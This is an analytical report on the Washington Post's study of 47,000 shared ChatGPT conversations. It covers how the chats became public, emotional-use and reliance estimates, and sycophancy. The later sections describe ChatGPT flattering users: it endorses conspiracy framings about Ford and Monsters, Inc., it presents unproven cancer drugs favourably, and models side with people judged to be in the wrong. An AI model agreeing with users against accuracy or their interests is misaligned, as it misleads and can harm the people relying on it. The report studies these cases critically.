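# The Washington Post's Analysis of 47,000 Shared ChatGPT Conversations (November 2025)

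## Where the conversations came from and what the Post examined

In November 2025 The Washington Post published an analysis of about 47,000 conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Users had made the conversations public by creating web links to them, and the Post obtained them through the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps copies of web pages. About one conversation in ten involved the user's emotions, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*, and ChatGPT told people "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The Post also found that users disclosed a lot of personal information. Gizmodo thought the analysis gave a less abstract picture of chatbot use than OpenAI's own statistics had. The accuracy of that picture depends heavily on how these conversations came to be public.

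### From private chat to public page

A ChatGPT conversation is private until the user presses a Share button, which creates a share link that opens the conversation for anyone who has it. Most chatbots work this way. Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes the same design in Claude, where the button places a snapshot of one conversation at its own web address and gives no access to the rest of the account. According to Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations*, a user might share a chat to send it to a close friend over WhatsApp or to keep the link for later.

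Sharing a chat and making it searchable were separate steps. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI added a tick-box labelled "Make this chat discoverable" to the window where users created a link, which Search Engine Journal described as a quiet addition. Smaller, greyer text below the label explained that ticking the box let the chat appear in web searches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google*. If a user left the box empty, the shared page was still public but was not supposed to appear in Google. OpenAI also warned users against sharing sensitive material and let them delete their links.

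Deleting a link does not delete copies that others have already made. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, which can outlast both the original page and its search engine entry. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), an investigation by an online newsletter and the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur, traced the archived chats to the Share button and did not mention the tick-box as a condition. It is unknown how many of the archived chats had the box ticked or how the Archive found each address. This affects how to read the Post's findings, because someone who ticked the box had at least had the word "discoverable" in front of them, while someone who only made a link may have had a single reader in mind.

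### The summer of 2025

Fast Company broke the story in the last week of July, after finding nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google search results. That number is probably an undercount, since Google may not index every page. Many conversations contained nothing personal, but others included enough detail about the user's life to point to a particular person, even though ChatGPT does not display users' names on shared pages.

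OpenAI at first defended the labelling as "sufficiently clear", but gave way within days. On Thursday, July 31 (The Washington Times, 2025), Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, announced on X that OpenAI had removed the option. Stuckey called it a "short-lived experiment" to help people find useful conversations, and said OpenAI ended it because it "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things", as Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*. OpenAI was also working to remove the chats from search results. In the same announcement, Stuckey stressed that users had opted in twice, first by choosing a chat to share and then by ticking the box (quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*).

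Engadget noted that nobody had hacked or leaked anything. But two deliberate clicks are weak evidence that a person understood the outcome. In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that a substantial number of users had exposed their chats without meaning to. He took the episode as a lesson in how hard privacy settings are to design.

Removing the checkbox did not delete copies that others had already saved, and the number of known copies kept rising. On August 5, 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported that a researcher had gathered a set more than twenty times the size of Fast Company's. Around the same time, on the day nearly 50,000 chats disappeared from Google's index, Digital Digging announced that it had found some 110,000 complete conversations in the Wayback Machine. The Irish Times' *Thousands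 of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* reported the finding on August 11.

Digital Digging had asked Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, whether OpenAI had tried to have the archived pages taken down. Graham replied that the Archive had received no large-scale request to exclude ChatGPT share links, from OpenAI or anyone else, and that it would probably honor one from OpenAI. While OpenAI was removing the chats from Google, full copies remained open in the Archive to anyone who knew where to look.

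Conversations with other chatbots also became public, though ChatGPT was the largest case. 404 Media reported in *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* that the Archive held conversations with several companies' chatbots. In July 2026, Fortune found shared Claude conversations in Google's results, where they had appeared at least once before.

### What the Post had in hand

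The Post's analysis appeared in the first half of November, and the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) included it in a selection of data journalism from November 5 to 17. Gizmodo reports the number of chats, that they came from the Internet Archive, and the main findings, but not the method. Independent coverage does not explain how the Post arrived at 47,000 conversations, whether people or a classifier (a program, usually a language model, that sorts text into categories) decided which ones counted as emotional, or how often those decisions were right.

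Two companion articles drew on the same material, one on ChatGPT's medical answers and one on its writing style. For the medical article, *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'*, Fowler picked twelve health conversations from the 47,000 and had a physician grade them. The twelve date from June 2024 through July 2025. If the rest are of similar age, the collection predates GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the models OpenAI was promoting by the time the Post published. Fowler also discloses that the Post has a partnership with OpenAI.

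Other people also collected shared ChatGPT conversations. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) gathered chats in August 2025 to study privacy risks in *Chatbot Confessions*. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a research dataset from public links to conversations with five chatbots, which they found through the Wayback Machine. In *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine*, a newsletter for reporters, Hakan described compiling a list of the archived pages and starting to download them.

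| Who counted | Where the ChatGPT chats were | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Company | Google | nearly 4,500 |
| 404 Media | Google | nearly 100,000 |
| Digital Digging | Wayback Machine | 110,000 |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | web archives and search engines | 102,683 links, of which 88,733 yielded a conversation |
| Yan and colleagues | public links, found through the Wayback Machine | 102,740 |
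| Hakan | Wayback Machine | 101,464 archived pages, possibly with repeats |
| The Washington Post, according to Gizmodo | Internet Archive | about 47,000 |

The totals from the archive are so close that these collectors probably drew on much the same pool. The Post's set is less than half that size. The difference could have a mundane cause, such as failed downloads, duplicates or a restriction to one language (English accounts for 61.8 percent of the ShareChat dataset). Each would produce a somewhat different collection, and readers can't tell which applies without knowing the Post's method.

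Outsiders also can no longer check the source. Hakan's program ran for about three days and saved more than 10,000 pages. When Hakan tried to fetch the rest a few days later, the Wayback Machine refused every request, and Hakan concluded that all the chats were gone. The newsletter came out between the Post's analysis and the newsletter's December 12 sequel, *The Curious Case of ChatGPT-share* (Hakan, 2025), so the chats had become inaccessible by December 12 at the latest. It is unclear from the refusals whether the Archive deleted its copies or only closed them to the public, or whether OpenAI had eventually made the request that Graham was still waiting for in August.

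An exact repeat of the analysis would therefore need the Post's own files. The collection used by Mollaeefar and colleagues can't replace them, because the researchers promised to delete it after publishing their study. ShareChat is the best substitute. It is open to researchers and holds twice as many ChatGPT conversations as the Post examined, dated from May 2023 to August 2025. Researchers could use it to count "yes" and "no" or to sort conversations by emotional content. The finding on personal disclosure would be harder to repeat, because Yan and colleagues removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details before releasing the data.

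### Who shares a conversation, and which ones

All these collections suffer from selection bias, the error that arises when the cases in a study differ systematically from the cases they should represent. ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users in August 2025, by OpenAI's count, and the archive held about a hundred thousand of their conversations. Size is the lesser problem, because a random sample of 47,000 would give very precise percentages. But these conversations were included only because someone chose to share them and the Archive then happened to save the page, and neither event is random.

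The first limitation Yan and colleagues list for their own collection, ShareChat, is that people who share conversations probably pick ones they consider appropriate or valuable, which tilts the data toward certain kinds of exchange. They see a sign of this in the rate of toxic messages. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9 percent of user messages in ShareChat, against 6.05 percent in WildChat, an older collection whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers record them. Part of that gap probably comes from WildChat's anonymous use, which, as Mollaeefar and colleagues note, drew a disproportionate amount of toxic conversation. In a third collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the rate was 3.08 percent, close to ShareChat's.

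Conversation length is a clearer sign. The ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat average 5.28 rounds of message and reply, compared with 1.61 in WildChat and 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The median is only 2, so a minority of very long conversations raises the average. People may share long conversations more readily, or long conversations may be more common on ChatGPT itself than on the research sites. The data can't show which. The other limitations listed in *SHARECHAT* are the uneven mix of chatbots, the use of language models to sort the text, and analyses that are meant only as illustrations. Of these, only the sorting bears on the Post's analysis. When Yan and colleagues checked their topic classifier against human judgments on 100 English messages, it was right 82 percent of the time. Errors at that rate could easily change the measured share of a category that makes up a tenth of the total.

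One advantage of shared chats is that people wrote them without an audience and shared them afterwards, whereas people in WildChat knew that researchers would see what they typed. Yan and colleagues conclude that neither kind of collection is the ground truth and that researchers should read them side by side.

Selective sharing could plausibly have distorted each of the Post's findings in either direction. Embarrassment would keep many emotional conversations out of the archive, which would make the Post's figure of one in ten too low. But people also show friends the exchanges that moved or alarmed them, and emotional conversations may be longer, which would make the figure too high. If users were twice as likely to share an emotional conversation as any other, the true proportion would be about 5 percent, and if they were half as likely, it would be about 18 percent.

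The ratio of "yes" to "no" is sturdier. Users may well prefer to pass on answers that agree with them, particularly when they want to win an argument or spread a theory. Others share a chat because ChatGPT contradicted them or got something badly wrong. Suppose that agreement made an answer twice as likely to end up in public: the true ratio would then be five to one instead of ten to one. To produce the whole imbalance out of an even split, sharing would have to favor agreement tenfold, and nothing in the ShareChat data suggests a preference that strong. Selection might change the size of the ratio, but it is unlikely to have created it. (What the ratio means is a separate matter, since many questions simply have "yes" as the right answer.)

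Mollaeefar and colleagues argue only that shared chats understate personal disclosure. They call their figures a lower bound because users considered these chats fit for public sharing and would reveal more in the ones they kept private. That is probably right for secrets, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's inference, from the public backlash, that users had not understood how public a shared chat was. A person who sends a link to a colleague or a relative has not screened it for strangers. Some of the chats people most want to pass on, such as a draft contract or a job application, are also full of names and addresses, and long conversations, which are common among shared chats, give users more room to reveal things. The rate of disclosure could be higher in private conversations than in the archive, but the archive alone cannot establish this.

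Fowler hand-picked the twelve conversations that received medical grades, which added another round of selection. The grades can show that ChatGPT gave real people both excellent and dangerous answers, but not how often it gave either.

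## Emotional conversations and OpenAI's figures on reliance

People talked to ChatGPT about their emotions in about 10 percent of the conversations the Post examined, or some 4,700 chats. Gizmodo compared this with an earlier OpenAI figure of under 3 percent and acknowledged that the two might rest on different methods. One important difference is that the Post's figure is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's is a share of messages.

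A hypothetical example shows how much counting messages instead of conversations can change the result. Suppose 100 conversations have ten messages each, and that ten of those conversations contain three emotional messages each while the rest contain none. Then 10 percent of the conversations are emotional, but only 3 percent of the messages (30 of 1,000) are.

Most real shared chats are shorter than that, however. At ShareChat's average of 5.28 rounds, a hundred chats would contain about 528 user messages, and 3 percent of those is about 16. If ten of the chats were emotional, they could average only one or two emotional messages each before the total passed 3 percent. Someone who brings a breakup to a chatbot may well write more than that, so the difference in units probably explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

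### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's low figure most likely comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by the company's own researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming. The study used a language model to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT messages by topic, one message at a time, with up to ten earlier messages for context. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of messages, and games and role-play another 0.4 percent, according to a summary from the United Nations University.

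Each message could have only one of 24 topics, so a request for help with a letter to an estranged sister might count as writing, and a question about sleeping badly after a divorce might count as health. The share of messages that involve emotion is therefore probably higher than 1.9 percent.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also sorted messages by purpose. It classed 11 percent of use as "expressing", meaning that the user was neither asking for something nor getting a task done. This usually involved personal reflection, exploration or play. Plenty of it must have been cheerful or trivial, so 11 percent is too high as a measure of emotional use. But the same study gives 2 percent or 11 percent depending on the label, and the Post's one in ten falls between them.

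Counting whole conversations can also mislead, because some people use one chat for everything, from recipes to homework to their marriage. One sad evening is then enough for months of messages to be counted as a single emotional conversation.

### Emotional use and emotional reliance

Emotional reliance on ChatGPT is much narrower than emotional use, so the Post's one-in-ten figure does not show that such reliance is widespread. In OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab use the term "affective use" for any use that involves emotional engagement, which would include asking ChatGPT for comfort after a funeral. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the worrying pattern of emotional reliance as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense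 of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations.

The Post counted conversations, which makes it hard to measure reliance in this sense. Identifying reliance requires knowing whether the same user keeps coming back and what has happened to that user's friendships and work in the meantime. A single anonymous page rarely shows either. The 4,700 emotional chats could come from nearly as many people who each had one bad day, or from a much smaller group who talk to ChatGPT every night. Some chats may contain plain signs of reliance, such as a user writing that they have nobody else. Those chats would show that reliance exists, which OpenAI already accepts, but showing that it is widespread would require counting people.

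OpenAI published an estimate of that kind on October 27, 2025, shortly before the Post's article. It put the share of weekly users who show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15 percent, and the share of messages at 0.03 percent. With the 700 million weekly users that OpenAI gave alongside its usage study, 0.15 percent comes to about 1.05 million people. Gizmodo complained that OpenAI's percentages for psychosis and other mental health problems mostly ignore the millions of people behind them, and the same complaint applies here. (OpenAI also gives 0.15 percent for users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is a separate estimate, though some people may fall into both groups.)

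The estimate is uncertain, and OpenAI warns that it may change materially, because small measurement errors can greatly distort the estimated rate of a rare condition. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 1,500 out of every million ChatGPT users really are over-attached, a classifier that finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag about 2,500 people, four in ten of them by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, the measured rate would be above 1 percent, when the true rate is 0.15 percent.

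A classifier also misses users who depend on ChatGPT but never write about that dependence. False alarms would affect the Post's one-in-ten figure much less, since a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would shift it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### How OpenAI and MIT looked for emotional cues

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describe the most detailed attempt to find emotional conversations automatically. They wrote 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem problems, problematic use and possible dependence. If one of these is positive, the system runs the related narrower ones, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether ChatGPT has called the user "honey".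 Otherwise it skips them, which saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion.

In the basic version, the narrower classifiers judge each message separately, and one positive message marks the whole conversation. Phang and colleagues note that this biases long chats toward false positives. If the model wrongly flags 1 percent of messages, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly mark about 5 percent of five-message conversations but about 40 percent of fifty-message ones. The researchers added an analysis that adjusts for this, and in their main study of everyday ChatGPT use they had the model judge each conversation as a whole. If the Post let a single message decide whether a chat was emotional, its figure has the same bias, which would be strongest in the minority of shared chats that are very long.

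The main study used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations, which no human read. The vast majority contained none. These conversations took place in Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, so the rates don't apply to typed chats. In a preliminary comparison of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers gave positive results three to ten times as often for speech as for text.

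The uneven spread of the cues may carry over to typed chats. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users, most people rarely or never triggered any given classifier, but in the top tenth, a few triggered one in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' rates held steady or fell, while a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues could also check the labels against a survey of the users, and people who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. If use is this concentrated among typed chats, a few prolific sharers could account for a noticeable part of the Post's 10 percent.

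### What the 28-day trial can show

Counting chats can't show whether emotional conversations make people reliant, but an experiment might. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked volunteers to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned participants to receive daily prompts on personal subjects, receive daily prompts on impersonal subjects or choose their own subjects. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

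The trial's comparison of topics is the most relevant to the Post's finding. For the same amount of daily use, people with personal prompts ended the month slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent on ChatGPT. Both differences faded among those who talked longer each day. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that personal conversation by itself causes dependence. But it was a mild test, because prompts such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for" are much less emotional than what someone might type in the middle of the night after a separation.

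Heavier users were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harms people who use it a lot, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. People who were already becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. Across all participants, loneliness fell a little over the month, and so did contact with other people. Since no group went without a chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't rule out that holidays or the season caused both changes.

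Even the randomized comparisons may be biased. Participants with the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those with text, so the version people got partly determined how long they used it. The main analysis adjusts for that time, which can bring back the bias that random assignment is meant to remove. More than 60 percent of the recruits did not complete the study, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The average participant also used ChatGPT for only 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so the trial provides little evidence about people for whom reliance is a serious worry.

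### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI took its main measures on reliance before the Post published its article. On October 3, 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI trained the updated model to encourage users who show signs of reliance to turn to other people. In the company's example, a user prefers talking to AIs over real people, and ChatGPT replies warmly that it is there to add to human company, not replace it.

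According to OpenAI, the update cut undesired replies in conversations about reliance by about 80 percent in real use, compared with the August version of GPT-5. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7 to 97.6 percent, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety report. Clinicians who graded replies found a smaller improvement, with 42 percent fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o, an older model.

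Without the starting rate, readers can't work out how many bad replies remain after an 80 percent fall. OpenAI also built the hard test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which tilts it against the older model. OpenAI says that error rates on the test do not represent ordinary use. A language model graded the answers against OpenAI's own guidelines. The 42 percent figure comes from a different comparison with a different baseline, but it deserves more weight because clinicians made the judgments.

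Clinicians assessing replies about mental health, suicide and reliance reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time. Random verdicts would match about half the time. A score of 97 percent means the replies nearly always met OpenAI's standard, though clinicians disagreed on roughly one reply in four.

OpenAI kept and extended the tests in later system cards, and with GPT-5.1, in November 2025, it included emotional reliance among its standard checks before a release. The new model did somewhat worse on that measure, though the decline was much smaller than the gain from the October update. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI also distinguishes tracking live conversations from running the hard tests, which it describes as closer to a worst case. Those tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, so the new model has to recover from them.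 In a note on the same card, Willison found "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain.

By August 2026, OpenAI was also testing an updated GPT-5.6 against simulated users who try to draw out bad replies about mental health, and it had added separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests in general. All these tests grade ChatGPT's replies. A model could pass them all while the number of attached users grew, so the results can't be used to update the 0.15 percent figure.

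The Post's chats can't show whether the October update worked either, because they probably predate it.

### Newer counts

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* (2026) gives a better idea of how common emotional conversations are. It uses ChatGPT conversations that a panel of volunteers in the United States shared with researchers from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. A language model classified each conversation under one of 28 main subjects, based only on the user's messages. Health and medicine was the most common, at 10.2 percent. A second count of every conversation about health, including emotional support, put the share at 22 percent. Emotional support made up a fifth of that.

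A fifth of 22 percent is about 4.4 percent of all conversations, less than half the Post's 10 percent. This is the closest available comparison because both figures are shares of ChatGPT conversations. Panel members volunteered and knew that researchers would study their chats, so some may have held back, but they shared a year of conversations rather than selecting individual ones. "Emotional support" is also narrower than talk about emotions, so the Post's figure need not be wrong. If the definitions are at all similar, though, the archive probably contains a larger share of emotional conversations than ordinary use does.

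The New York Times reported in November 2026 on an internal OpenAI document with a figure of about 15 percent for life advice. That figure means little unless we know whether it is a share of messages, conversations or users. Life advice is also a broad category. A person can ask ChatGPT whether to take a job in another city without being emotionally attached to it.

The largest number comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which reports that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet are "AI companion users". For this survey, the polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 people for Elon University in May 2026 and questioned the 1,000 who qualified. The survey is not independent of the Post, because three members of the newspaper's editorial staff helped write the questionnaire.

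| Source | Share | Of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Post, according to Gizmodo | about 10% | shared ChatGPT conversations | talk about the user's emotions |
| Chatterji and colleagues, as summarized by UNU | 1.9% | ChatGPT messages | relationships and personal reflection |
| Rutgers University | about 4.4% (calculated) | panel members' ChatGPT conversations | emotional support |
| OpenAI | 0.15% | weekly ChatGPT users | possible heightened attachment |
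| Rainie and Husser | 27% | US adults who use the internet | any of seven personal uses of a chatbot in six months |

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, describes 27 percent of adult internet users as people with "significant emotional or social interactions" with chatbots. That description is too strong, because one of the seven qualifying uses was to amuse or entertain oneself. A person who had asked any chatbot for a limerick in the past six months could count as a companion user. Entertainment was the most common of the seven uses, at 66 percent of the group. Only 32 percent of the group had discussed their feelings or things on their mind, and 20 percent had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which is about 9 and 5 percent of all adult internet users.

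The survey's questions about attachment are more useful. Of the companion users, 24 percent would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters, and 11 percent would rather talk to AI than to friends or family. The second group amounts to about 3 percent of adult internet users in the United States, which is about twenty times OpenAI's 0.15 percent. The populations differ, and the survey covers all chatbots over six months, while OpenAI looked at ChatGPT in a single week. Someone can also prefer a chatbot without relying on it, and still see friends and hold down a job. But part of the gap may well be real, because a survey can pick up attachment that people admit to when asked, while OpenAI's classifiers can only detect attachment that users express in their messages.

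## How often ChatGPT agreed, and whether that shows sycophancy

According to Gizmodo, the Post found that about 17,500 of ChatGPT's replies began with a word such as "yes" or "correct", roughly ten times as many as began with "no" or "wrong". Gizmodo took this as evidence of a major problem with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when accuracy or the users' own interests call for something else. The count supports only the weaker claim that ChatGPT's opening verdicts were nearly always favorable. It doesn't measure how often they should have been unfavorable.

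### What opening words can measure

The coverage doesn't give the total number of replies, so the share that began with "yes" is uncertain. RTÉ's *How to detect text which has been written by ChatGPT* says the Post's separate study of ChatGPT's writing style covered more than 300,000 messages from June 2024 to July 2025. Assuming those are the same replies, between 5 and 6 percent opened with "yes" or something similar and about half a percent with "no". A rougher estimate gives a similar result. At ShareChat's average of 5.28 rounds per conversation, 47,000 conversations would contain about 248,000 replies, and the 17,500 "yes" replies would be 7 percent of them. The ten-to-one ratio of "yes" to "no" therefore describes perhaps one reply in fifteen.

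Many of those replies must have been harmless. "Yes" is the right answer to someone who asks whether water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, and a normal way to accept a request to shorten an email. People also like to check things they already half know, so even an honest chatbot would say "yes" more often than "no".

Suppose users ask ChatGPT to confirm 1,000 beliefs. At a ratio of ten to one, it says "yes" to about 909 of them. A perfectly accurate chatbot would produce that ratio if the users were right 909 times. If they were right only 800 times, ChatGPT would have endorsed at least 109 of their 200 mistakes. Telling these cases apart would require checking whether each "yes" was correct, and the independent coverage mentions no such check.

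A "no" can be sycophantic too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, give the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong", and is told that they did nothing wrong. The reply contradicts the user but tells them what they hoped to hear. The researchers call this social sycophancy, meaning that the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image, whether or not it agrees with their explicit claims. ChatGPT can also disagree without saying "no", for instance by starting with "Not quite". A count of opening words treats the first kind of reply as evidence against sycophancy and may miss the second.

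### Ford and Monsters, Inc.

The Post's examples are better evidence of sycophancy than its ratio. One user asked about the Ford Motor Company's role in "the breakdown of America", and ChatGPT described Ford's support for the North American Free Trade Agreement as "a calculated betrayal disguised as progress". Another typed a fragment connecting Alphabet, Google's parent company, with the Pixar film *Monsters, Inc.* and a "global domination plan". ChatGPT offered to "line up the pieces" and presented the film as an allegory of a "corporate New World Order". According to Gizmodo, the Post found that ChatGPT often fitted its answers to the user's tone and preconceptions. Both replies seem to do this, although neither quoted passage contains the word "yes".

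But judging how far an answer shifted requires seeing what ChatGPT would tell a user who asked neutrally or from the other side. Plenty of economists and politicians have criticized the trade agreement, so ChatGPT might well have given some of the Ford answer in response to a neutral question, though probably without the phrase "calculated betrayal." The *Monsters, Inc.* reply is hard to defend unless the user was joking or writing fiction, and the one-line prompt isn't enough to tell. Two exchanges out of 47,000 also can't show how common such replies were.

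### A doctor grades twelve chats

Fowler had Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, judge whether ChatGPT's agreement was warranted on health questions. Wachter graded the twelve hand-picked chats out of 10. He gave four a perfect score and four a failing one, and the average across all twelve was 6.5. He admitted that he would have been wrong himself about an uncommon liver problem in one of the chats with a perfect score.

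In the chat that scored 1, a user asked for a message telling a man with a testicular tumor about the antiparasitic drugs fenbendazole and ivermectin "and why it might help". ChatGPT wrote a string of jokes that presented the drugs as worth looking into and suggested finding an open-minded doctor. Neither drug has a proven benefit for cancer patients. ChatGPT didn't mention that standard treatment cures about 95 percent of testicular cancers. Wachter attributed the failure to training that makes ChatGPT nonjudgmental, or even sycophantic.

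In a chat about the safety of the coronavirus vaccine, a user kept citing research that supposedly supported their own theory, but ChatGPT refused every time to endorse it. ChatGPT may have gone along with the cancer user because that user asked it to write something with a predetermined conclusion, whereas the vaccine user argued for a factual claim that ChatGPT could reject. Two chats are too few to establish this, but the explanation fits the distinction Cheng and colleagues draw between agreeing with a claim and going along with a person.

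ChatGPT also lost marks for faults that had little to do with agreement. Its answer to a question about a friend who had fainted scored a 6 because ChatGPT never asked how the friend was doing. The average of 6.5 is a grade for medical usefulness, and sycophancy is only one of the faults that lowered it.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Brianna Bower, replied that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had "improved significantly" at giving accurate health information and asking follow-up questions. Fowler retested some of the prompts in mid-November. The newest ChatGPT still asked no questions about the fainting friend but now recommended going straight to the emergency room, and Wachter raised the grade from 6 to 7. The grade for the cancer answer rose from 1 to 3. The new answer mentioned "very limited human data" for the two drugs, but not that the tumor is highly curable. Both answers improved, but by less than Bower's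 description suggests.

OpenAI has since reported larger gains. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update of GPT-5.6 Sol scores 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The document has no separate test for sycophancy.

### What people would have said

One way to judge whether a chatbot agrees too much is to compare it with how often people agree in the same situation. Cheng and colleagues made that comparison for 11 language models in a study that *Science* published in March 2026. GPT-4o was one of the models, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The researchers gave the models three sets of personal questions and statements and used a language model to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done.

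On 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the person's action 39 percent of the time. The models' rate was 47 percent higher in the 2025 preprint and 48 percent higher in the published version. (The preprint's wording fits a relative increase, to about 57 percent, but also an increase of 47 points, to 86 percent.)

The second set, a better test of sycophancy, consists of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. One writer had left trash hanging on a tree in a park without trash cans. O'Brien (2026) reported in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* that ChatGPT blamed the park and called the writer "commendable" for having looked for a can. Reddit voters aren't a neutral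 moral standard, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect American norms. But the 51 percent is much better evidence of sycophancy than the Post's ratio, because each time a model sided with the writer, it contradicted the human verdict.

The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or deceptive actions. When the models took a clear side, they endorsed 47 percent of the statements. The typical model took a side on only 1,432, so it explicitly approved of about one in ten of the full set. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings also hold when they count implicit approval.

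In the preprint's live experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other participants did, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Flattering language does not seem to have caused these effects. The psychologist Cinoo Lee, a co-author, told reporters that delivering the same content more neutrally made no difference.

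Participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologized. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the sycophantic model may have made people more stubborn, the other model may have made them more conciliatory, or both.

### When agreement does not change the decision

An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include such a group. Each of 1,500 participants did ten of 30 tasks, such as choosing investments or dividing money with another person, and first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary model, or a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic.

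The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, but it still moved people away from that leaning. Compared with no chat, it narrowed the gap between participants who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic model weakened this effect, but people still ended up no further apart than they would have without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3 percent had predicted that the AI would push people apart.

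Their explanation is that the model supplied enough useful information to outweigh its slant. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the model made people somewhat more accurate. An agreeable reply can still leave a user better informed, so the Post's figure of 17,500 is not a count of harmful answers.

The two experiments' findings on what users like also seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic model, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable. Both findings can be true, because the first experiment compared the sycophantic model with one that withheld its endorsement, and the second used an ordinary model that was already fairly agreeable. The topics also differed, and most people have less pride at stake in an investment task than in a family quarrel.

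Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) suggests that sycophancy depends heavily on the subject. From a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It used a language model to judge whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of the conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 percent of the conversations and, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9 percent where the user did not.

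Anthropic used its own model to grade its own product, and ChatGPT's rates could be quite different. But if ChatGPT's sycophancy varies similarly by topic, the Post's ratio combines many unremarkable agreements about recipes and code with a smaller number of replies about marriages and beliefs, where agreement is riskier.

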